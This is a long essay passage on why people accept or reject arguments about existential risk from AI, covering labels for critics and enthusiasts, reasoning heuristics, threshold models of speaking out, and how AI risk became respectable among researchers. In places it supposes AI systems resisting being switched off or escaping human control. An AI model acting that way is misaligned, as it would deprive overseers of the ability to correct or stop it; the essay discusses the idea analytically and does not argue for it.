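Yampolskiy then sorted the objections into six groups, one of which he called "biased objections". Besides diagnosing the critics, he answered most of the objections, usually in a few sentences. One objection was that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, and he replied that the risk does not depend on whether a machine feels anything. Another was that we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and he replied that we can't simply switch off computer viruses, which are far less capable. He dismissed one batch of arguments as too weak to describe, but directed readers to other people's replies.

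The "biased" group is less convincing. It includes the worry that talking about AI risk could cost researchers their funding, which is a motive and not evidence about the risk. But it also includes the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, which an unbiased person could easily consider a good reason for doubt. Yampolskiy answered that this objection misrepresents what researchers believe, and that a majority vote can't settle a scientific fact. The second answer also counts against his own definition of AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, because a majority can't settle the question for believers either.

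He was inconsistent about expertise too. He discounted the opinions of psychologists and web developers because they had no training in AI safety, and those of many AI researchers because they had the wrong training. But when critics complained that leading safety researchers don't write code, he classed the complaint as biased. If only people who work on AI safety count as experts on the danger, most experts will be people who were worried enough to enter the field. This is circular, like inferring that critics are shocked because they criticise.

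Yampolskiy thought it difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. Less worried AI researchers tend to know fewer safety terms, but worried researchers have more reason to learn them. His remark encourages readers to assume that any sceptic is either ignorant or dim.

To his credit, he disclosed that, as a safety researcher, he stood to gain if his field flourished. He proposed that juries of scientists from outside the field weigh the evidence for particular claims. Such juries would do more to control bias than guessing at motives would, although the proposal seems inconsistent with his complaints about outsiders.

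Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) went further in diagnosing critics in a longer survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They sorted objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so a reader learns that an objection is mistaken before learning what it is. They hoped to reveal the critics' motives implicitly, but later said they could not in good faith judge whether any sceptic had an ulterior motive.

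The survey does answer its critics' arguments. Critics such as the computer scientist Michael Littman had argued that nobody can design safety measures for a machine nobody understands, which he compared to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The survey replies that safety researchers have already published a good deal and that AI is already in use. But it also cites Rohin Shah among those who think there is plenty of time to prepare. Shah studies AI safety himself, and he put the chance of things going well by default at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that they won't, so he has hardly dismissed the danger.

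### Carrico's "Robot Cultists"

Opponents of the enthusiasts make a similar argument. They say enthusiasts need radical claims to be true and so would accept them whether or not they were, which means nobody has to answer their arguments. This has the same weaknesses as calling critics shocked. Opponents often infer the need from the belief, and someone who longs to live forever may still have a sound argument about ageing.

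Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, spent years criticising what he called "superlative" technology. He knew the movement well because he was a fellow of IEET, a transhumanist-leaning think tank, from 2004 to 2008. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) claimed that futurists had turned the attributes of God into engineering projects. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became "superlongevity", and perfect benevolence became "superabundance". Theologians had never reconciled the original attributes. For example, it is hard to see how a God who knows about every horror and could prevent it can also be perfectly good. Carrico thought the technological versions inherited this incoherence and made sense only when they borrowed from ordinary goods, such as well-founded knowledge, consensual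 healthcare and shared wealth.

This is a real argument against anyone who expects technology to remove every human limit. It doesn't refute the risk argument, which requires a machine much more capable than the people opposing it but not an omniscient one. Carrico accepted that no technology could deliver literal omniscience. He thought enthusiasts were disguising an impossible wish as a possible one, and he traced the wish to a "deep fear of finitude and contingency". He was describing futurists as panicking about death and chance, much as Yudkowsky had described critics who panicked about the future.

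Carrico wrote that most of his critics either denied that his political concerns were relevant, which probably made them unserious, or disapproved of his politics, which probably made them reactionaries. This left them little room to reply. At least one critic fits neither description easily. *Superlative Summary* (2007), a page collecting Carrico's writings on the subject, includes a point-by-point exchange with a reader who took existential risk seriously and shared his irritation with libertarian dogma among transhumanists. But the reader was not a libertarian, and had little interest in the critique of AI insofar as it was an attack on libertarianism.

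In *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007), Carrico conceded that many transhumanists were probably harmless, amiable science-fiction enthusiasts, and said a few were his friends.

Carrico's case against AI enthusiasm was stronger when he turned to particular predictions. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he attacked people who treated AI as the inevitable result of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He argued that if their ideas about intelligence were wrong, faster chips would no more produce a superintelligent machine than a growing pile of abacuses would. He also pointed out that AI's champions had repeatedly expected it to arrive soon and had always been wrong. He called their hopes "faith-based" and "pseudo-scientific", but readers can assess his argument without accepting those labels.

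Carrico's abacus comparison has lost some of its force. By 2021 Yampolskiy could point to AI systems that, unlike piles of abacuses, kept improving as their builders made them larger and gave them more computing power. Carrico could still reply that this improvement may stop well short of superintelligence.

Carrico's favourite label for transhumanists was "Robot Cultists". A blog post in The New Atlantis, a journal whose writers are also critical of transhumanism, advised him to drop it. The post said that the comparison with a cult was mostly wrong, and that repeating it made Carrico sound as insular as his targets. It also quoted, with enthusiasm, a passage in which he mocked transhumanists for blaming their failures on imaginary armies of disease-loving Luddites. Carrico was right to object if transhumanists were inventing motives for their opponents, but in the same passage he attributed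 their views to wish fulfilment and called them idiotic.

### TESCREAL and "doomer"

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined a more elaborate label, TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism resembles Extropianism. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

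In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced this bundle of ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. That history might explain why some people want to build AGI, but it can't show whether a machine could escape human control. They also argued that engineers can't test an undefined "AGI" for safety as they would a system built for a particular job. This second argument doesn't depend on any connection between the seven movements and eugenics.

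In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan allowed that the label is somewhat useful because it identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both expect AI to transform the future. Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

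Torres has called TESCREALism a secular religion and "profoundly dangerous", but has also supported this with the argument that people who care about trillions of possible future lives might be willing to neglect or harm people alive today. Brennan replied that effective altruist funders support work for both present and future people, and that ordinary concern about climate change also gives weight to people not yet born. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because those who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI more, whatever their philosophy. This goes a little too far, since two people who both put the risk at 1% could disagree about how much to spend on it if they value future generations differently. Brennan also speculated that what Torres really dislikes may be analytic moral philosophy, but gave plenty of arguments as well.

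Torres doesn't fit easily into either side's diagnosis. According to Brennan, Torres used to be a longtermist philosopher and now supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That is close to Yudkowsky's position on what to do about AI. Both Torres and Carrico spent years among people who discussed radical technologies, so unfamiliarity poorly explains why they turned against the movement.

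The TESCREAL label has a legitimate use in judging how many independent opinions there are. If many people who worry about AI share the same assumptions and read the same authors, we should not count their opinions as independent. The same applies to critics who learned about the movement from Torres.

"Doomer" is a blunter label, for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. It suggests a gloomy temperament, and some people may well predict disaster whatever the evidence. We would be right to discount their predictions as much as Clara's, but we would still need to answer their arguments.

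The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, a supporter of transhumanism, diagnosed people on both sides in a single book review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He dismissed much of the worry about AI as "doomsterism" that often borders on hysteria. He argued that new forms of life needn't exterminate old ones, since bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells and birds have flourished alongside mammals. This answers the claim that AI must destroy us because it is the next step in evolution, but not the risk argument, which concerns what a particular system would be trying to do and whether people could stop it.

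One of the books under review was by Adam Becker, a science journalist who thinks Silicon Valley's hopes for AI and space are fantasies. Becker had written that everyone at a Mars base would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković replied that an early settlement would need supplies but a later one could probably support itself. Readers can judge this exchange without knowing Becker's state of mind. In a footnote, however, Ćirković suggested that something, perhaps the rise of private space companies, had "so thoroughly terrified" Becker that he gave up rational discussion. His evidence was that Becker had written a much more open-minded article in 2018, but that change of opinion is what the fear was supposed to explain.

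## Why might people reject a radical claim before weighing its argument?

Ćirković thought that fear had stopped Becker from reasoning, but people can also reject a radical claim without being afraid of it. They may find it too silly to consider, lose track of the argument halfway through, or have learned to distrust clever arguments in general. Some may take the claim seriously in private but keep quiet because of what their colleagues would think. None of these explanations shows whether the claim is true, but evidence can help us choose between them because each implies that different people will resist the claim and different things will change their minds.

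### It sounds absurd

The absurdity heuristic means rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without examining the reasons for it. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes it as the counterpart of a habit already known to psychologists, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Something that looks nothing like the typical case seems impossible. People who judge this way would reject both an egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks.

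Rejecting claims that sound absurd usually works, because most such claims, like the claim that an object will fall upward, are false. Yudkowsky suspected that people judge these claims more harshly when someone wants something from them. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street will get a milder reaction than one who plans to jump off a cliff and have the little blue man catch him. If he is right, a warning about AI should meet more resistance when it comes with a request for money or new laws.

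Yudkowsky described three situations in which the heuristic misleads people. They may know a law of nature that overrides appearances, as when someone can calculate that a helium balloon will rise. They may have abstract evidence that conflicts with common sense. Or they may be thinking about the distant future, when what counts as normal will have changed. In 1913, for example, prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that radio would carry human voices across the Atlantic.

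Yudkowsky concluded that people who cried "absurd" over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". Several commenters doubted this, arguing that he was considering only the strange predictions that came true. One quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

Some arithmetic can help settle how much a claim's strangeness should count against it. Suppose one in ten absurd-sounding claims turns out to be true. We can score a forecaster on ten such claims by multiplying the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. A higher score is better.

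| Probability the forecaster gives each claim | Score when one of the ten is true |
|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 |

If one in ten claims is true, a forecaster who gives every claim a 1% chance is ten times too pessimistic, but still scores about nine times better than one who says "I don't know". Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only for people who assign probabilities below about one in a thousand. Strangeness can therefore be a good reason to start with a low probability, but it can't justify near-certainty that a claim is false.

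If people reject the risk argument because it sounds absurd, seeing a capable machine should persuade them more than hearing a better argument. Yudkowsky thought people might struggle to accept the calculation about the balloon until they watched it rise. Someone who found the idea of a thinking machine ridiculous should likewise find it less so after a long conversation with one. Hearing the claim often should also make it seem less absurd, even without new reasons for it.

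### The listener is missing some steps

A listener may also reject a conclusion because they lack the ideas that lead up to it. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts a speaker must share before the listener can follow the point. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that people habitually underestimate this number. He traced the habit to life in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, who all had the same background knowledge. Someone who discovered an oasis had to explain where it was, but not why anyone would want water. In such a band, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or a fool.

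Yudkowsky gave no evidence for this history, but the problem he described doesn't depend on it. His example was a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This argument impresses a physicist, who knows how well simple theories have done from Newton to Einstein. Someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting and thinks the biologist arrogant for treating it as decisive, while the biologist decides that the listener is stupid.

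People may reject an argument about AI risk because they lack the background it assumes. A listener who hears that an AI might resist being switched off may think the speaker believes computers have a survival instinct, and reasonably conclude that the speaker is confused. The listener doesn't know about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Sceptics can have the same trouble explaining their arguments. An engineer who has trained AI systems for years may see at once why a particular disaster couldn't happen, yet sound evasive to a philosopher who has never trained one.

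Yudkowsky's remedy was to start from what the audience already accepts. He thought explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. His 1999 rule about minimising jumps between shock levels also called for small steps, but to prevent alarm rather than to supply missing premises.

However, an argument with many steps can also go wrong in many places. If a listener is 90% sure of each of six steps, given the ones before it, they should be only 53% sure that all six hold. They may understand the whole argument and still doubt it, and a speaker who blames inferential distance will keep explaining things the listener already knows. The speaker can check the listener's understanding by asking them to restate the argument. A listener who restates it accurately and still rejects it is not missing any steps.

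If inferential distance is the main obstacle, people with the least background should resist radical claims most, and a patient explanation should help no matter who gives it. An impressive demonstration shouldn't make much difference, because it doesn't supply the missing premises.

### It sounds like a film

Many people first met the idea of machines turning on humanity in films such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer starts a nuclear war. They may class any similar warning as entertainment without asking what the argument is. The claim is then too familiar rather than too strange, so repeating it with the same images could make them more likely to dismiss it.

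Science fiction could also have the opposite effect and make people take a radical claim more seriously. People tend to think an event more likely when they can picture it easily, and films make catastrophes easy to picture. Yudkowsky expected science-fiction fans to be a better audience for his ideas than the general public. To separate the two effects, researchers could describe the same risk to two groups, using robots for one and a fault in power-grid software for the other. If the association with fiction causes people to dismiss the claim, the group told about the software should take it more seriously.

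### When ignoring an argument is reasonable

People may have good reason to refuse to consider a clever argument. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Alexander found him completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, until the replies to them convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

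He stopped believing after he read other cranks, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong, so his feeling of being convinced was very weak evidence that an argument was right. He decided to trust professors of archaeology and ignore ingenious arguments about ancient history. He named this policy after "learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.

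Suppose that a listener hears a startling claim of a kind that proves true one time in a thousand. They don't know the subject well. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that they will find no fault in a skilled advocate's argument. If it is false, the chance is still 60%, because they would miss most mistakes. After hearing an argument in which they can find no fault, they should give the claim a probability of

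(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0015.

The argument has raised their probability from 0.10% to 0.15%. An expert who would catch 99% of bad arguments learns much more from finding no fault in this one.

| Probability before the argument | Listener who misses most mistakes | Expert who catches 99% of bad arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 91% |

A layperson who is unconcerned and an expert who is alarmed may therefore both be reasoning well about the same argument. The starting probability matters just as much, and people can disagree about it in good faith. Someone who compares the risk argument to prophecies of the end of the world will start with a very low probability, lower than someone who compares it to early warnings about other powerful technologies.

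Alexander considered the extreme case, in which a false argument sounds exactly as good as a true one. Hearing an argument should then leave a person's probability unchanged. He also said he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility of being wrong about ancient history, but this doesn't follow, because a person who started at one in a thousand should stay there. Even that probability might deserve some attention when the claim concerns human extinction, since few people would board a plane with a 0.15% chance of crashing.

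Alexander thought that most people are right to reject beliefs that sound "weird", since otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. But what sounds weird depends on who a person spends time with. He pointed out that in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work. Similarly, someone whose friends all work on AI safety might refuse to consider a good argument that AI poses little danger.

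Alexander also acknowledged that although people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. In a later essay, *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he asked how to avoid being the man who hears about evolution and stops thinking because he finds it obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans. Some people answer that others will correct us, which Alexander called "a coward's way out".

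Deferring to experts works well for judging Velikovsky's claims about ancient history, because archaeologists agree that they are wrong. It gives less guidance about existential risk from AI, because distinguished researchers disagree about it. If laypeople reject the risk argument because they defer to experts, we would expect growing agreement among experts they trust to persuade them, but not a more eloquent version of the argument. We would expect experts themselves to respond to the quality of the argument.

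### The cost of speaking first

Other people may half believe a claim and say nothing. Sociologists and economists have several names for this, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists them among the explanations for surprising events such as the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In "pluralistic ignorance", most members of a group have private doubts and each thinks they are the only one. "Preference falsification", the economist Timur Kuran's term, means publicly stating a preference one doesn't hold. In a "spiral of silence", people who think they are outnumbered go quiet, which makes their view seem even less common.

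The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behavior can depend heavily on the order in which its members are willing to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before the benefits of joining them begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In his example, 100 people stand in a square where a riot might break out. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if no one else does, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99.

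The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 join. A second crowd is identical, except that somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1.

| Round | Rioters with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Rioters with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
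| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the second crowd, nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one broken window. The average threshold is almost the same in both crowds, 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. Yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

We can calculate the outcome for any set of thresholds. If r(t) is the proportion of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose thresholds are x or lower, then

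r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when the two sides are equal. Granovetter tried this with thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread of the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

Now suppose that the 100 people are researchers, and that joining in means saying publicly that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. A few will say so whatever anyone thinks. Someone who needs a permanent job may wait for forty colleagues to go first, much as Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be slower to strike. Two fields with almost the same private views could then look completely different, with everyone speaking up in one and only one person in the other. Stated opinion in the quiet field could also change very fast without any new argument.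 If one of the two researchers whose threshold is 2 became willing to follow a single colleague, 99 more people would soon speak up. Observers might call this a mass conversion, although 98 of those 99 would be no more willing to speak than before.

The model applies equally to sceptics. Employees of an AI safety organisation might all suspect that the danger is exaggerated but each wait for someone else to say so.

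Chance also matters. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and about 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to follow them. So about half the crowds would produce one rioter or none, even though a crowd with the city's exact mix of thresholds would all riot.

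Granovetter didn't test his model on real groups. Macy and Evtushenko found in simulations that its results are less fragile if people are slightly unpredictable, acting against their threshold about 3% of the time on average. They simulated groups of 100 at the point where Granovetter had found a sudden jump in participation. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their threshold exactly. Virtually all did so within 25 rounds when people were unpredictable, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met, which led others to join. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, but in groups of ten the outcome still depended heavily on luck.

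The absence of one person might keep a small laboratory quiet for years, but probably not a large profession whose members are mostly willing to speak. If two large fields disagree in public for decades, their members more likely differ in what they believe or in what they would risk by speaking out.

If concern for their reputation keeps people from accepting a radical claim publicly, their anonymous answers should differ from their public ones. Endorsements by their peers should also change their public answers much more than their anonymous ones. If the anonymous answers change just as much, people are probably treating the endorsements as evidence, as Alexander does with the opinions of archaeologists.

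### Weirdness points

Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who now writes as Peter Wildeford, based practical advice on the reputational explanation. *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014) compares unconventionality to a currency. Someone who urges friends to become vegan, sign up for cryonic storage, support open borders and give away half their income will probably persuade them of nothing. Hurford expected advocates to have more success if they picked one of these causes and were conventional about everything else, including clothes. Social psychologists use a similar term, "idiosyncrasy credits", for the tolerance of odd behaviour that a person earns from a group.

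He suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and not talk about it much at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Following this advice could be sensible for each person and still produce the silence that Granovetter described. If the researcher with threshold 1 in Granovetter's example follows it and waits for one more colleague to speak, the number who speak falls from 100 to one.

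Hurford said his evidence wasn't strong and he was sceptical himself. One commenter objected that influential supporters such as the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn judged ideas largely on their content, and that some people listen only to those with unorthodox views. *The economy of weirdness* (2015) considers what happens if odd opinions divide an audience. If each of three unrelated opinions drives away half of the remaining listeners, an audience of 1,000 shrinks to 125. But if the same people dislike all three, the first opinion drives away 500 and the other two drive away no one else. Someone who mainly wants a devoted following may then gain by holding several odd views.

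By 2022, Hurford thought that effective altruism had enough credibility to be somewhat weird, and that this had helped it draw attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was unsure whether his original post had done more good than harm. His change of mind fits the reputational explanation, since a more credible movement can be weirder before people dismiss it.

### Keeping the subject out of science

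A profession may also have an interest in keeping a subject outside its field. Philosophers have long looked for the feature that distinguishes science, and Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could prove it false. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, examines how scientists draw the line in practice, which he calls "boundary-work". The label "science" is valuable because schools teach chemistry rather than alchemy, and public funds go to physicists rather than psychics. By controlling the label, scientists gain authority and jobs, deny them to rivals, and protect their research from political interference.

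Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. One of his rivals was the Church, which called for national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague. Tyndall encouraged an experiment to test whether death rates at one hospital fell after the nation prayed for its patients, but nobody carried it out. His other rivals were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs had convinced many people that progress didn't need scientific research. According to Gieryn, scientists present their work as practical or theoretical depending on which description best distinguishes them from the rival at hand.

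An AI researcher might similarly say that her field builds and measures real systems, and that talk of superintelligence belongs to philosophy or science fiction. She may be sincere and right, but the distinction also protects her field's reputation. People who worry about AI draw boundaries too, as Yampolskiy did when he discounted AI researchers who had no training in safety. Boundary-work can be justified, as it is when chemists exclude alchemy.

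If boundary-work explains the resistance, established researchers should resist most, because their authority depends most on where the field's boundaries are. A famous outsider shouldn't sway them much, but they should become more receptive when respected colleagues present the risk in a form that is standard in the field, such as an experiment that other laboratories can repeat.

### What each explanation leads us to expect

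Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a single change of opinion may fit more than one. If people become more worried after using an impressive new AI system, the radical claim may have stopped seeming absurd, or they may have treated the system as evidence for it. Comparing groups is more informative, because the explanations predict initial resistance from different groups. In the table, "exposure" means hearing the claim repeatedly, and future shock is included for comparison.

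| Explanation | Who should resist most | Should exposure move them? | Should a trusted messenger? | Should visible capability? | Should peers' endorsement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | People uneasy about radical technology in general | Yes, in small steps | A little, by reassuring them | Unclear: it could alarm them or make AI familiar | A little |
| Absurdity heuristic | People for whom capable AI is outside everyday experience | Yes | A little | Yes, strongly | A little, by making the claim sound normal |
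| Inferential distance | People with the least relevant background | Only if it supplies the missing steps | Only if the messenger explains well | Little | Little |
| Association with science fiction | People who know the idea mainly from films | No, if the images stay the same | Yes, if the messenger avoids those images | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable caution | People who cannot check the argument | No | Yes, if the messenger is an expert | Yes, as far as it is evidence of danger | Yes, if the peers are well informed |
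| Reputational cost | People with insecure positions, in public more than in private | Little | Little, unless the messenger's support makes speaking safer | Only if it makes the subject respectable | Yes, mostly in what they say publicly |
| Boundary-work | Established researchers in the field | Little | Only if the messenger is a respected insider | Yes, if they can study it by their usual methods | Yes, strongly |

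## How did AI risk become a respectable subject among AI researchers?

Much of the risk argument was in print by 1965, yet most AI researchers ignored or mocked it for another fifty years. In September 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI put his name to a paper warning that machines might permanently escape human control. The argument had changed much less than its reception, so something else must explain much of the shift. Possible explanations include capable machines, respected endorsers and large sums of money. These arrived at different times, so the history helps us choose between them.

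### Warnings from the founders

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass people and that we should expect them to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded the study of automatic control, made a similar prediction in 1960. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that more capable machines bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

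The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. In the 1990s he wrote that the word "survival" should perhaps be replaced with "extinction".

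These men risked little by speaking, because they were already eminent and did not ask anyone to stop work or pay for anything. Their prestige did not make the subject respectable, which suggests that a few famous advocates are not enough when the machines can do very little.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both became prominent sceptics of AI risk.

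*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the report by Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman, says the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. One group of members suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The report does not include that explanation. The closest it comes is a remark that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing.

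Boundary-work explains some of this. The co-chairs contrasted expert opinion with the views of futurists, novelists and film-makers, and mentioned a forthcoming film about the Singularity as one reason the public was paying attention. But panel members also wanted more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help people study how likely it was. Horvitz's 2014 memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a much longer project back to the panel.

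In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on programs that could plan and reason if somebody supplied a description of the world, and now machines could produce that description themselves. Selman added that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned.

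A machine that recognises a cat weakens the assumption that advanced AI is too far away to bother with, which was the only reason for comfort in the panel's report. It is not evidence about whether later machines will have the wrong goals. Selman noted that researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching still could not agree on what to do about it.

### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, while this change was under way. It set out the risk argument at length and in academic form. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave similar warnings that year. Russell was harder for AI researchers to dismiss than Bostrom, Hawking or Musk because he worked in their field.

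In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought researchers from universities and industry to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Afterwards it published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Signing carried almost no risk for them, because the letter did not mention extinction or propose slowing AI development. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and about $7 million of it went to 37 projects, so university researchers could now win grants to work on the subject.

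A few months later, Scott Alexander published a list of supporters in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only respected industry scientists and full professors with highly cited papers who had made several strong statements. He also argued that the two sides disagreed less than the rival lists of prominent names implied, because sceptics and believers both thought, more or less, that a few bright people should start on the problem but nobody should ban AI research.

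This moderate version of the risk argument was easy to endorse. In late January 2015 the BBC had reported Horvitz's view that people would not lose control of AI, and he could support safety research without contradicting that view.

### The Etzioni dispute

In September 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. He had polled AAAI's fellows, an elite group, and 80 of the 193 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, his only question was when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom defines as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field.

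| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. An expert may expect a danger to arrive in forty years and still want people to prepare for it, as many do with climate change. They joked that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that Bostrom had explicitly declined to claim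 that a breakthrough was near, and that he thought the experts he surveyed gave too little probability to late dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni's survey showed, though his figures did support the more modest claim that most of the fellows who replied saw no emergency. Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was also thin. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 of the 100 had replied, and "on balance bad" covers outcomes far short of extinction.

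The fellows answered the survey anonymously. Three-quarters of those who replied expected machines to eventually surpass people in practically everything, although the subject still had a bad name in public. This fits the idea that researchers were keeping quiet about AI risk, but it is weak evidence, because a person can expect superintelligence without fearing it.

Etzioni had also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for that in his published response, and Bostrom accepted the apology. Someone with less standing than Bostrom might reasonably have wondered what colleagues would say about them.

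Etzioni did tell Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He later listed some "canaries", or signs that advanced AI was getting close, and *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises them. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Language models were solving most of those sentences within a few years, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Naming such signs in advance gives others a fair way to check whether a sceptic is responding to evidence.

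### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so.

Hinton explained the change to *MIT Technology Review*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Hinton concluded that its learning method might be better than the brain's. Copies of a digital model can also share what they learn, so something learned by one of ten thousand copies can be passed to all the others. He now doubted his career-long assumption that making computers more like brains would make them better.

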